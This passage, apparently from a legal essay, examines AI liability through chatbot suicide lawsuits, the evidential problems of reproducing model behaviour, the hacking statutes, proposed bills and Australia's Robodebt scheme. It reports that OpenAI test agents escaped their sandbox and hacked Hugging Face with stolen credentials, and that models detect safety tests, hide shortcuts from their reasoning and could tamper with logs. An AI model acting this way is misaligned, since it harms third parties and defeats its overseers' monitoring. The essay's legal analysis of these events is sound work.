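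The critics are right about incidents that happen during testing. A manufacturer is not liable under the product directive if it proves that it neither marketed the product nor put it into service, and a developer could use this defence for a model it was still testing. The victim could sue for negligence, but would get no special help in proving what happened inside the developer's laboratory.

### American suits over chatbot conversations

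The best-known American ruling is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She alleged that he had become addicted to Character.AI, an app where users talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, and that many of these chatbots insisted they were real people. The company argued that strict liability could not apply because its chatbot was software, not a tangible good, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

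Judge Anne Conway let the product claims proceed in May 2025. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she treated the app as a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". A missing age check would count as a defect in the app. A single cruel sentence from a chatbot is harder to classify, since it expresses something but was produced by the model's design.

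The judge also accepted that Google could be liable as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that Google had invented and first built the model behind Character.AI, and had supplied computing services without which the app could not exist. Google would not have been liable as a component maker merely because the app used technology similar to what Google had already published. Google could also be liable for helping Character Technologies commit a wrong, but Garcia would have had to prove that Google actually knew of the wrongdoing, which strict liability does not require. The judge dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Futurism.

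The defendants also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred every claim. Judge Conway was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties later settled on confidential terms, so the court will not decide the question in this case.

The ruling did not decide whether Character.AI was defective or contributed to Sewell's death, because at this stage of an American lawsuit the judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a claim. No jury decided those questions either. In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc* (2023), a California judge similarly ruled, provisionally, that it was enough for the claimants to allege that the Uber app was a product, and left the evidence for later. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, warns that early victories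 like Garcia's may offer false hope about how such lawsuits will end.

Most of the attention has now moved to OpenAI. In February 2026, a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against it so they could proceed together, the National Law Review reports. The *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI rushed it to market without adequate safety testing. The claimants rely on familiar law, arguing in *Raine v. OpenAI*, for example, that ChatGPT failed to perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026).

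Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the claimants, filed three more suits in October and expects them to join the coordinated cases. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide after philosophical conversations with ChatGPT. When KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* on 1 December, the families did not yet know whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible. The San Francisco court does not appear to have ruled on whether ChatGPT is a product.

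States have also sued. Florida was the first, in June 2026, and its attorney general wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable (Stan, 2026, *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*). Eight more states filed separate but partly identical complaints on 14 October (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

For premise (2), these cases are evidence that the existing rule is unclear, rather than that no rule exists. "Product" is an old word that may or may not cover a chatbot, much like "representative" in Reyes's tenancy statute. A tribunal with power over such claims could interpret the word for the parties, and the judges who have had to interpret it are not inventing a new kind of liability. Few small-claims tribunals will decide these cases, because a claim over a child's death is worth far more than they can award.

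### Why a model's act is hard to reproduce

Many of the new questions in these cases are factual. What the model wrote is usually the easiest to prove, since the user often has a copy. How often the model behaves that way, and why, is much harder to show. An engineer who suspects a faulty brake can test the same brake again, but repeating a conversation with a chatbot may prove very little.

One reason is random sampling. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, and the software then usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply once in 10,000 attempts. An expert who asks the question 1,000 times has about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous reply, because 0.9999 to the power of 1,000 is roughly 0.905. The expert would need about 30,000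 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A company that shows a tribunal a hundred harmless replies has therefore shown only that the dangerous one is not common.

The expert also needs the same version of the model. Companies replace their models often, and a new version may lack the fault or have new ones. The suits that Tech Justice Law filed in October 2026 concern GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Even with the right version, the reply may have depended on hidden instructions from the deployer, the model's stored notes about the user, or a web page that has since changed. If the model was acting as an agent, the expert would also have to recreate the computer systems it was working in.

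Good logs would solve much of the problem of proving what a model did. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, observes that agents, including some that hacked other companies, left a great deal of evidence in logs and in their written reasoning in recent incidents. But some deployers keep few logs or soon delete them, and the developer may hold records that the deployer never sees. Rein also warns that logs are only useful if the agent cannot tamper with them. A tribunal should therefore ask who could have altered a log, including the agent, before treating it as accurate.

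### Tests the model recognises and reasoning it leaves out

A re-run can also mislead because the model may recognise it as a test. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI has found that its newer models can often recognise tests too, and a model that does so may give the answers evaluators expect. In the Volkswagen diesel scandal, cars similarly ran more cleanly when their software detected an emissions test. Volkswagen's engineers had programmed that behaviour, whereas a model can acquire it without anyone intending it.

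A model can suspect a test without behaving differently, so some re-runs may still be useful despite the 96% figure. The risk also depends on the method. If an expert gives a chatbot the exact text of the original conversation, with the same settings and instructions, nothing in the input shows that it is a re-run. The risk is greater when the expert writes new conversations to see how general the fault is, or puts an agent in a simulated company network, where unrealistic data or tool responses can reveal the simulation.

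A tribunal might also use the reasoning that many models write before they answer or act. If an agent wrote that it would use another firm's password because its own had failed, that would be valuable evidence. If it wrote nothing about the password, that would be much weaker evidence that it hadn't used it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized the model for taking shortcuts and accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The penalty had partly taught the model not to write about its shortcuts.

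This was one accident in training, and Google says it does not normally penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A tribunal would still need to know how the developer had trained the model before it could infer much from a reasoning trace that mentions nothing wrong. This kind of evidence may also get worse. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found in pre-release tests of frontier models that many of the properties that make them possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

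### What a tribunal can do about missing evidence

Tribunals have some advantages here because their rules of evidence are looser. A member can consider a screenshot, an exported chat history or a developer's published safety report without a long argument about admissibility, so a claimant with a few hundred dollars at stake does not have to pay a witness to authenticate every page. But relaxed rules cannot restore a deleted log, and a screenshot is easy to fake, so the member still has to decide how much to trust it.

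An expert member who understands language models could help more, because they would know to ask which version produced the reply, how many times the company had repeated the question and whether it had used the original instructions. The member could direct the parties to run one agreed test instead of arguing about two bad ones. Members may use their expertise to assess the evidence, but fairness requires them to let both sides respond if they rely on a fact that neither has raised. An expert member also cannot explain the model's reply if its own developer can't.

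The law does not always require an explanation of why a model behaved as it did. In a product claim, it may be enough that the chatbot repeatedly encouraged a child to starve. A negligence claim depends more on what the company tested and what it did about earlier complaints. Ordinary documents and witnesses can prove that, and the company usually has them.

If the company does not produce them, the tribunal can draw an adverse inference, which means assuming that the missing evidence would have hurt the company's case. The tribunal in *Moffatt* drew this kind of inference about the fare. Such an inference is fair when the company controls the evidence and has no good reason to withhold it. The European Union's directive applies the same principle, but it requires the court to presume a defect when the defendant fails to disclose evidence.

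Both tools are weaker against a company that never kept the evidence. The directive requires a defendant to disclose only evidence it has, so a company without logs breaks no disclosure order. A tribunal could draw an inference against a company that deleted its logs after a complaint, but a much weaker one if the company deleted them routinely a month earlier. It would also be unfair to draw an inference against a small deployer because a developer on another continent refused to share its records.

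A tribunal limited by (1a) cannot order every company that uses AI agents to keep logs, but it can find that a particular company was careless to let an agent act in its customers' accounts without recording what it did. The claimant would then have proved a breach of duty, but would still need some evidence that the agent caused the loss.

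## Knowledge and intent when an AI agent acts on its own

A company can be careless or sell a defective product without anyone there knowing that something has gone wrong. But some legal rules require a particular state of mind, such as knowledge or intent, and an AI agent may do the prohibited act when nobody at the company has that state of mind. If existing law has no rule for some AI-caused harms, as premise (2) claims, these cases are the most likely examples. Laws against hacking are a good test because in 2026 several companies' AI agents broke into other organisations' computers.

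### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. Some of the agents escaped the test environment and used stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for information that would help them with the test. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and suspected an AI agent, but did not know whose. OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its own models were responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

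Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, later told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents. Roughly 1,200 of them messaged each other on a shared board, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, as Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*. METR found that some agents described their conduct in their reasoning as "out of scope and unethical". Another agent called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

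Other companies have had the same problem as OpenAI. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests, and that Meta and Google made similar disclosures. The companies describe the hacks as inadvertent results of testing.

### The wording of the hacking laws

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Congress first passed in 1984. It is primarily a criminal statute, but people who suffer damage or loss from a violation can also sue. California has a similar law in section 502 of its Penal Code, which likewise allows private claims. Three provisions matter most here:

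| | Federal Act, section 1030(a)(2) | Federal Act, section 1030(a)(5)(B) | California Penal Code, section 502(c)(7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited conduct | Accessing a protected computer without authorization, or beyond it, and obtaining information | Accessing a protected computer without authorization and causing damage | Accessing a computer without permission, or causing such access |
| State of mind about the access | Intentional | Intentional | Knowing |
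| State of mind about the damage | None | Reckless | None |

No tribunal currently hears claims under these statutes. Suppose a legislature gave one that power, and Hugging Face brought a claim against OpenAI under section 1030(a)(2) for the cost of dealing with the intrusion.

Most of the elements would be easy to establish. Hugging Face's servers are "protected" computers because the term covers those used in interstate commerce. Hugging Face had not authorised the agents to enter, and the agents obtained confidential information. The federal Act also requires a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, and Hugging Face probably spent more than that investigating some 17,000 automated actions. The tribunal would then have to decide whether OpenAI itself accessed the servers and, if so, whether it did so intentionally. Under California's provision, it would instead decide whether OpenAI knowingly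 accessed them or caused the access.

### Whose access it was

The closest authority on the first of these questions is a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court for California and eight other western states. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser with an optional AI agent called the Assistant, which can shop on Amazon for its user. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon had told Perplexity that it did not permit this, and sued under the federal Act and section 502. In March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued.

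The Ninth Circuit set that order aside in August. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, reasoned that the federal Act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person. The Assistant, however advanced, was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court therefore concluded that the customer had used the tool to access Amazon's computers. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, and sending instructions to the Assistant did not by itself amount to access. The court reached the same conclusion under section 502.

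The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. It left open whether another company might control its agent closely enough to gain entry through it, and it did not address whether Perplexity could be liable in tort, the part of the law that includes negligence. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns against reading the decision as general protection for companies that provide AI agents.

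OpenAI would find it hard to use the decision as a defence. Perplexity could point to a customer who had asked the Assistant to go to Amazon, but OpenAI had launched the agents itself and set their task. If anyone used these agents to enter Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI did. OpenAI could answer that it used them only to attack targets inside the test, and that a person whose dog slips its lead has not used the dog to enter a neighbour's garden. That answer has some force under the federal Act but less under section 502, which also covers causing a computer to be accessed, because the intrusion would not have happened without OpenAI's test.

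If the agents are only tools, they make intent harder to prove. A burglar who opens a window with a crowbar enters intentionally because the burglar knows what the crowbar is doing, but it is possible that nobody at OpenAI knew what the agents were doing.

### LASST v. OpenAI

A pending case in San Francisco raises the same problem. On 29 September 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in the California Superior Court over the Hugging Face intrusion. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CNBC described it as apparently the first public case that seeks to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems.

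LASST alleges that OpenAI broke section 502. For the mental element, it alleges both that the agents "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face without permission and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The complaint therefore does not depend entirely on whether an AI system can know anything.

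Hugging Face is not a party to the case. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told WIRED that the group sued because Hugging Face, "the obvious potential plaintiff", was not acting. The group is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices, and it has to show that it was injured itself. It says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the incident. That is a much less direct injury than Hugging Face's, so the court could dismiss the case without considering what OpenAI knew.

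LASST wants an injunction, not damages. The injunction would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly" accessing other people's computers without authorisation, either directly or through AI agents. That wording would have the same weakness as the statute, because if agents broke out again and no employee knew, OpenAI could say that it had obeyed the order. LASST has also asked for an order against unfair business practices, and a court might find it unfair to run dangerous tests at other people's risk even if nobody knew of a particular intrusion.

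OpenAI calls the Hugging Face matter "a serious incident" but says the lawsuit is "completely without merit". The court does not appear to have ruled on any of it yet. When it does, it does not have to follow *Amazon v. Perplexity* on section 502, because California's courts have the final say on California law.

### Attributing the agents' knowledge to the company

A company has no mind of its own, so courts treat what certain people know as the company's knowledge. If an OpenAI engineer had broken into Hugging Face in the course of the job, courts would normally treat the engineer's knowledge as OpenAI's. LASST's allegation that the agents acted knowingly depends on attributing an AI agent's knowledge to the company in the same way.

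There are good reasons to attribute an agent's knowledge to the company that uses it. An agent that writes "clearly infrastructure hacking" and goes ahead looks much like an employee who knowingly does something wrong. It would also be odd if a company could avoid a law against hacking by giving the work to software. Ayres and Balkin share that concern, but they would apply objective standards that don't depend on knowledge, rather than attribute the agent's knowledge to the company.

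Courts have so far attributed the knowledge of one legal person to another. An AI agent is not a legal person, and in *Amazon v. Perplexity* the Ninth Circuit treated one, the Assistant, as a tool. Both sides assumed that any intent the Assistant had belonged to someone else. Perplexity said it belonged to the customer, while Amazon wanted the Assistant's autonomous actions attributed to Perplexity. The court decided the case on access, so it did not have to choose. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system suggests that an English court would be cautious too.

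It is also unclear whether the agents knew anything in the sense that the statutes require. A model's written reasoning can be useful evidence of what it was about to do, though it may be incomplete. But a sentence that would prove guilty knowledge in a person's diary may not prove it in a model's reasoning. A tribunal would have to decide whether "knowingly" refers to a conscious state or only to having the information and acting on it, a question the people who wrote these statutes had no reason to address.

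Under the rule of lenity, American courts interpret a truly ambiguous criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The Ninth Circuit applies this rule to the federal Act even in civil cases, because the same words must mean the same thing in civil and criminal cases. A tribunal bound by that court could not settle its doubts about "intentionally" by choosing the reading that seemed fairer to Hugging Face.

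The rule has a sensible purpose here. A florist might hire an AI agent to find cheaper suppliers, and the agent might get into a wholesaler's private price list. If the agent's knowledge automatically became the florist's, the florist might have committed a crime without knowing that the wholesaler existed. The Ninth Circuit had a similar worry, noting that Amazon's reading of the Act could expose ordinary shoppers to prosecution for helping Perplexity.

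Attributing the agents' knowledge to OpenAI would therefore extend existing law. A higher court might do that, perhaps only for companies that build and test powerful agents themselves. But a tribunal limited by (1a) could not do it under the federal Act without ignoring the rule of lenity.

### What OpenAI's staff knew

Existing law allows a tribunal to consider what people at the company knew. The tribunal would ask who at OpenAI was running the test, what they had seen, and when, without having to decide whether a machine has a mind.

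The dates could matter a great deal in deciding what OpenAI knew. Bot Mutiny reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI took compromised software offline on 5 July and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents attacked Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. If the staff had learned by 5 July that agents were getting into other people's computers, and then started the same test again, Hugging Face would have a strong argument that they knew what would happen. Its case would be much weaker if the staff thought they had fixed the fault. OpenAI could also point out that it did not identify its models as the intruders until several days after Hugging Face announced the breach, which suggests that nobody at OpenAI was watching the attack happen.

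In some cases, the victim can give the defendant the required knowledge by telling it what is happening. The Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable in 2016 because it kept causing messages to be sent through Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. If Hugging Face had telephoned OpenAI on the first day of the attack and OpenAI had let the agents continue, OpenAI would find it very difficult to deny that it knew.

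Knowledge can also be spread among several employees. One engineer might have known that the safeguards were off and another that the agents could reach the internet, while neither knew that the agents were inside Hugging Face. American courts have disagreed about whether they may combine such pieces of knowledge. Even if a tribunal did so here, it might find only that the company knew of a risk.

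LASST alternatively alleges wilful blindness, which courts often treat as equivalent to knowledge. Under the test the U.S. Supreme Court set out in a 2011 patent case, defendants are wilfully blind if they believe a fact very probably exists and deliberately avoid confirming it. A manager who saw repeated alerts about outside connections and told the team not to open the logs would probably meet this test, but a manager who never thought to check would not, however foolish that was.

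Some lawyers think recklessness would be easier to prove. A reckless person knowingly takes a serious risk without good reason. Michael Zweiback, who used to lead the cyber section of the US attorney's office in Los Angeles, told Tucker that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents". Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, identify section 1030(a)(5)(B) as one of them. They think one could plausibly claim that a company disregarded a known risk if it switched off a capable model's safeguards, told it to exploit software flaws and left it some connection to the outside world.

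The wording of the section is a problem for this argument. "Recklessly" describes how the defendant caused the damage, but the defendant must still have accessed the computer intentionally. Being reckless about whether the agents would get out of the test is not the same as intending them to enter Hugging Face. OpenAI did intend its agents to hack, but apparently only within the test.

The two earlier cases that Cohen and colleagues cite do not remove the difficulty. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeal court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-replicating program spread through university, government and military computers without further direction from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a court found that car owners had adequately alleged intent when a manufacturer's remote update unintentionally damaged their vehicles. But Morris had written his program to get into other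 people's computers, and Porsche had sent its update on purpose. Both cases support liability for unintended damage after intentional access, but neither involved unintended access.

Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, is more doubtful than Zweiback. He told Tucker that nothing indicates the companies directed their agents to enter other networks, and that an agent's own intent would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies". They disagree less than it seems, because Zweiback was talking about a company shown to be reckless, while Raj was talking about what is publicly known. Sid Mody, another former cybercrime prosecutor, thinks the law could develop in several directions.

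### When nobody at the company knew

Suppose that the evidence showed carelessness at OpenAI but no knowledge. The tribunal might write:

"OpenAI's agents entered the claimant's computers without permission. The hacking statutes apply only to a defendant who acted intentionally or knowingly. While the intrusion was going on, no employee knew of it or deliberately avoided learning of it, so the claim under these statutes fails."

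This dismissal is the same kind of ruling as the one on Dana Reyes's double payment, where no employee of the landlord knew that the reference was false. Existing law requires it on these facts. Because a dismissal decides the claim, the case does not support the idea that the tribunal could not act. Premise (2) would be true of this case only if "has no rule" meant "has a rule that seems to give the wrong answer".

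Hugging Face could still bring other claims, such as negligence. It could argue that a company that trains agents to hack and weakens their safeguards can foresee that they might hack someone. Jack Nelson, a security officer and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the situation to owning a tiger and leaving its cage unlocked. Nelson was not sure that the models were quite like tigers, but the comparison shows why negligence is a more natural claim than hacking here. The tiger's owner is responsible for a bite even if he didn't intend it.

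Negligence might not cover all the losses. American courts often refuse negligence damages for purely financial losses, and most of what Hugging Face spent may have gone to investigating and repairing its systems. According to Wilson Sonsini, the Ninth Circuit left open claims for tortious interference and for trespass to chattels, which means interference with someone's movable property. Both ordinarily require intent, so they would raise the same problem again.

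### Section 1714.46 and the missing element

Under section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used artificial intelligence" alleged to have caused harm cannot argue as a defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". LASST relies on the section to prevent OpenAI from blaming the agents. In California, the section would also defeat the argument Air Canada seemed to make in *Moffatt*, that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

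Removing a defence does not ordinarily remove anything the claimant has to prove. For example, someone accused of stealing a coat raises a defence if they say that another person forced them to take it. If they say instead that they thought the coat was theirs, they are denying that they intended to steal, which the prosecution must prove in every case. A statute that abolished the defence of duress would therefore not make someone guilty of theft for taking a coat by honest mistake.

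OpenAI could likewise make two arguments. It could argue that the agents, rather than OpenAI, broke into Hugging Face, but section 1714.46 appears to exclude that argument. It could also argue that LASST has not proved that anyone at OpenAI knew. Knowledge is an element of section 502, and the wording of section 1714.46 does not relieve LASST of having to prove it.

LASST could reply that the two arguments are nearly the same in practice, because the agents' autonomy is the reason nobody at OpenAI knew. On this view, the legislature has achieved very little if OpenAI can win by saying so. This reply would be stronger if section 1714.46 applied only to hacking, but it applies to AI-caused harm generally. The section still matters in negligence and product claims, where the claimant need not prove knowledge and a company might otherwise escape liability by treating its agent as an independent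 wrongdoer. A court can therefore give the section a real effect without rewriting "knowingly" in another statute.

The Future of Life Institute (2026) has drafted a model state bill that illustrates the difference between barring a defence and creating liability. One provision would stop developers from defending themselves by saying that a model "acted on its own". Another would make developers of the most advanced models strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not even have to prove a defect. The second provision would be unnecessary if barring the defence were enough to create liability. California's section 1714.46 contains something like the first provision but not the second.

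### Whether existing law is enough

According to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026), Scott Bessent, who runs the US Treasury, and David Sacks, who used to be President Trump's AI czar, both think that the liability laws already in force do a better job than new rules would. Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for AI's creators to be "liable for what they build and generate", and he has opposed exempting AI companies from liability. On 9 October the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and repair any harm, and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility".

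An executive order of June 2026 also directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against anyone who uses AI to break into computers. The order applies more clearly to a criminal who sends an agent to steal data than to a laboratory that loses control of a test. When senators asked FBI director Kash Patel about the recent attacks, he suggested that the Bureau would focus on people who create models intending to commit a crime.

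Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, takes nearly the opposite view. He warns that AI agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". His warning is most convincing where a company took all reasonable care. A prosecutor could not prove knowledge, an injured person could not prove negligence, and unless product liability applied, the injured person would bear the loss. The warning is less convincing for the Hugging Face incident, where a claimant has a serious argument that OpenAI was careless.

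Paul Ohm of Georgetown University's law school holds a position between these two. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he told the Senate subcommittee that state tort law and the Federal Trade Commission's ban on unfair and deceptive practices could hold AI companies accountable in civil cases, and he praised the common law as flexible enough to handle new situations. But he thinks hacking laws may be of limited use because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. He told Liu that without clearer legislation there would be "a lot of confusing case law".

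Ohm's distinction fits the statutes better than either of the broader positions. Bessent's claim is reasonable if it refers to negligence, product liability and similar rules, which depend on what a company did, but it is doubtful for rules that depend on what a company knew. Existing law does not make creators liable for everything they build, so a government that wanted them to be would have to change the law.

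LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that one of Ohm's proposals would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act so that consumers could sue developers and deployers when an AI agent commits a cyberattack. Liu reports that Ohm also asked lawmakers to consider strict liability for the gravest harms AI agents cause: deaths, bodily injuries and damage to critical infrastructure. That proposal would make a company strictly liable if its agent disabled a hospital's power supply, but would not cover the florist whose agent read a price list.

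### Two bills in Congress

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to cover both the people who operate AI agents and the companies that develop them. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese report, gives the most detailed outline. A developer would be civilly and criminally liable if it had no reasonable safeguards against its agent hacking and knew, or should have known, that the agent was capable of hacking. The federal and state attorneys general could bring cases.

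The words "should have known" would fill the gap in the hacking statutes. A tribunal would ask whether OpenAI should have realised that its agents could hack and whether its safeguards were reasonable, so it would not need to find an employee who knew about the Hugging Face incident. The first question is easy to answer because the company was testing the agents for exactly that ability. This is close to a negligence inquiry, which is a moderate change for a claim over repair costs. It is a drastic change for a crime, because people do not usually go to prison for failing to realise something, and Murphy has suggested that executives could be imprisoned.

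The test for operators is less clear. 葉 describes it as knowing that the agent will recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking, while Roll Call reported before the bill's release that Hawley wanted users to be liable for reckless deployment. The difference could decide a case, because a business that ignored an obvious risk when setting up an agent would have deployed it recklessly but might not have known it would do any damage.

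Reports also differ on whether the senators had introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that they had, while LaCasse wrote a day later that they had announced plans to introduce it.

*Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Stanciuc reports that developers would be responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Hugging Face would then not have to prove knowledge or negligence, and a tribunal could decide most such claims by asking whether the agent had caused the loss. The objection that strict liability is unfair to careful companies would fully apply. But a company that chooses to run such agents can insure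 against the harm or build the cost into its prices, while the firm whose computers they enter has no say in that choice.

The CLAIM Act was still a draft in October, and neither proposal appears to have become law. Even if Congress passed both, they would probably not change the outcome for Hugging Face. The Constitution forbids Congress to punish conduct that was not a crime when it happened, and courts presume that new civil liability does not apply to earlier events unless Congress clearly says so. A claim about events in July 2026 would still depend on what somebody at OpenAI knew or whether the company had been careless.

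## What is lost when a decision binds only the parties

Suppose the tribunal awards Dana Reyes $1,200 because her landlord's AI agent sent a false reference. The next tenant with the same complaint has to argue the point again, possibly before a member who disagrees, which is the problem in argument (5). How much this matters depends partly on what the losing side does afterwards. In Australia, a government department lost hundreds of tribunal cases about one automated system and kept using it for years.

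### How Robodebt produced debts

Many Australian benefits depend on what the recipient earned each fortnight. Students and casual workers may earn a lot one fortnight and nothing the next, so they report their earnings as they go. Robodebt was the popular name for an automated scheme to recover money from recipients who had supposedly reported too little. A public inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), investigated how it had lasted so long.

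In the speech *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, Kyrou (2024), president of the tribunal that heard the challenges, explains how Robodebt worked. The system took the income that an employer had reported to the tax office, divided it evenly among the fortnights it covered, and compared the result with what the recipient had declared. If the figures differed, the recipient had to explain why. The department raised a debt against anyone who did not reply or whose explanation it rejected, usually without an official having looked at the file. It also added a 10% "recovery fee".

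Suppose a student works full-time for half a year, earning $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. She then returns to university and receives a benefit for 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting that she earns nothing. (Sums here and in the rest of the Robodebt story are in Australian dollars.) If her employer reports $13,000 for the whole year, the system averages this to $500 a fortnight and treats her as having concealed that amount in every fortnight on benefits. If earnings of $500 would have reduced her payment by $150, she supposedly owes $1,950, plus a fee of $195.

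The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had good reason to expect such mistakes. In 2014 it compared averaged debts with debts its staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). That year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, advised that such debts might not be consistent with the legislation. The government started a pilot in 2015 anyway and put the scheme online in September 2016.

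In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Carney (2026) puts the total at 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. Robodebt at times produced about 20,000 debts a week, as many as staff had previously calculated in a year. The government eventually had to repay or write off $1.751 billion. It repaid $746 million of this to some 381,000 people, according to Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The Royal Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the scheme raised debts against them.

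### Why the tribunal's rulings changed so little

A recipient could challenge a debt in the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The first hearing was private, normally with only the recipient present, and the tribunal did not publish the decision, partly to protect the recipient's privacy. Either side could then ask for a second hearing, which both had to attend and which usually led to a published decision.

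Terry Carney, the law professor whose figures appear above, was also a member of the tribunal, and he decided one of the most important cases on 8 March 2017. He had put several questions of law to the department and invited it to take part. The department did not appear, and its written submissions ignored two of the questions and did not discuss whether averaging was lawful. Carney held that averaged income was not enough evidence to prove an overpayment and so could not create a legal debt.

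That ruling settled one recipient's case. The department concluded that it had no grounds to appeal, but it went on averaging other people's incomes. In later cases, it also failed to tell the tribunal about the ruling, although the government's standards for its own litigation required it to.

According to Kyrou, members questioned the legal basis of averaging in 431 first-level decisions between 2016 and 2022 and accepted averaging in about 114. Carney counts only about 210 rulings that the scheme was unlawful, perhaps because in many of the 431 decisions members found a particular calculation unreliable without condemning the whole method.

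The department appealed none of the decisions against it. An internal recommendation of May 2018, which Kyrou quotes, warned that a challenge would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". Losing the occasional case did less damage, since each loss cancelled only one debt. Carney writes that the department avoided appeals by design, because it would have had to apply the same ruling from the higher level to everyone. He has a personal interest in what happened to his decision, but the Royal Commission similarly found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" in the unpublished decisions, according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*. The department's excuse was that not every member had rejected averaging, so the disagreement among members helped it to ignore the majority.

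In February 2019 a recipient named Masterton took her debt to the Federal Court. The department recalculated the debt within a week, and the Commission found that the department was trying to avoid a court ruling on averaging. Deanna Amato started a second case in June. According to Victoria Legal Aid's *Explainer* (2019), the department had claimed $2,754 from her, sent its letters to an old address and seized her tax refund before she knew about the debt.

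The Canberra Times' *Irrational government loses robodebt case in Federal Court* reports that the government conceded the week before the hearing. The court declared the debt invalid on 27 November 2019, with both sides' agreement. That month, more than two and a half years after Carney's ruling, the government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income.

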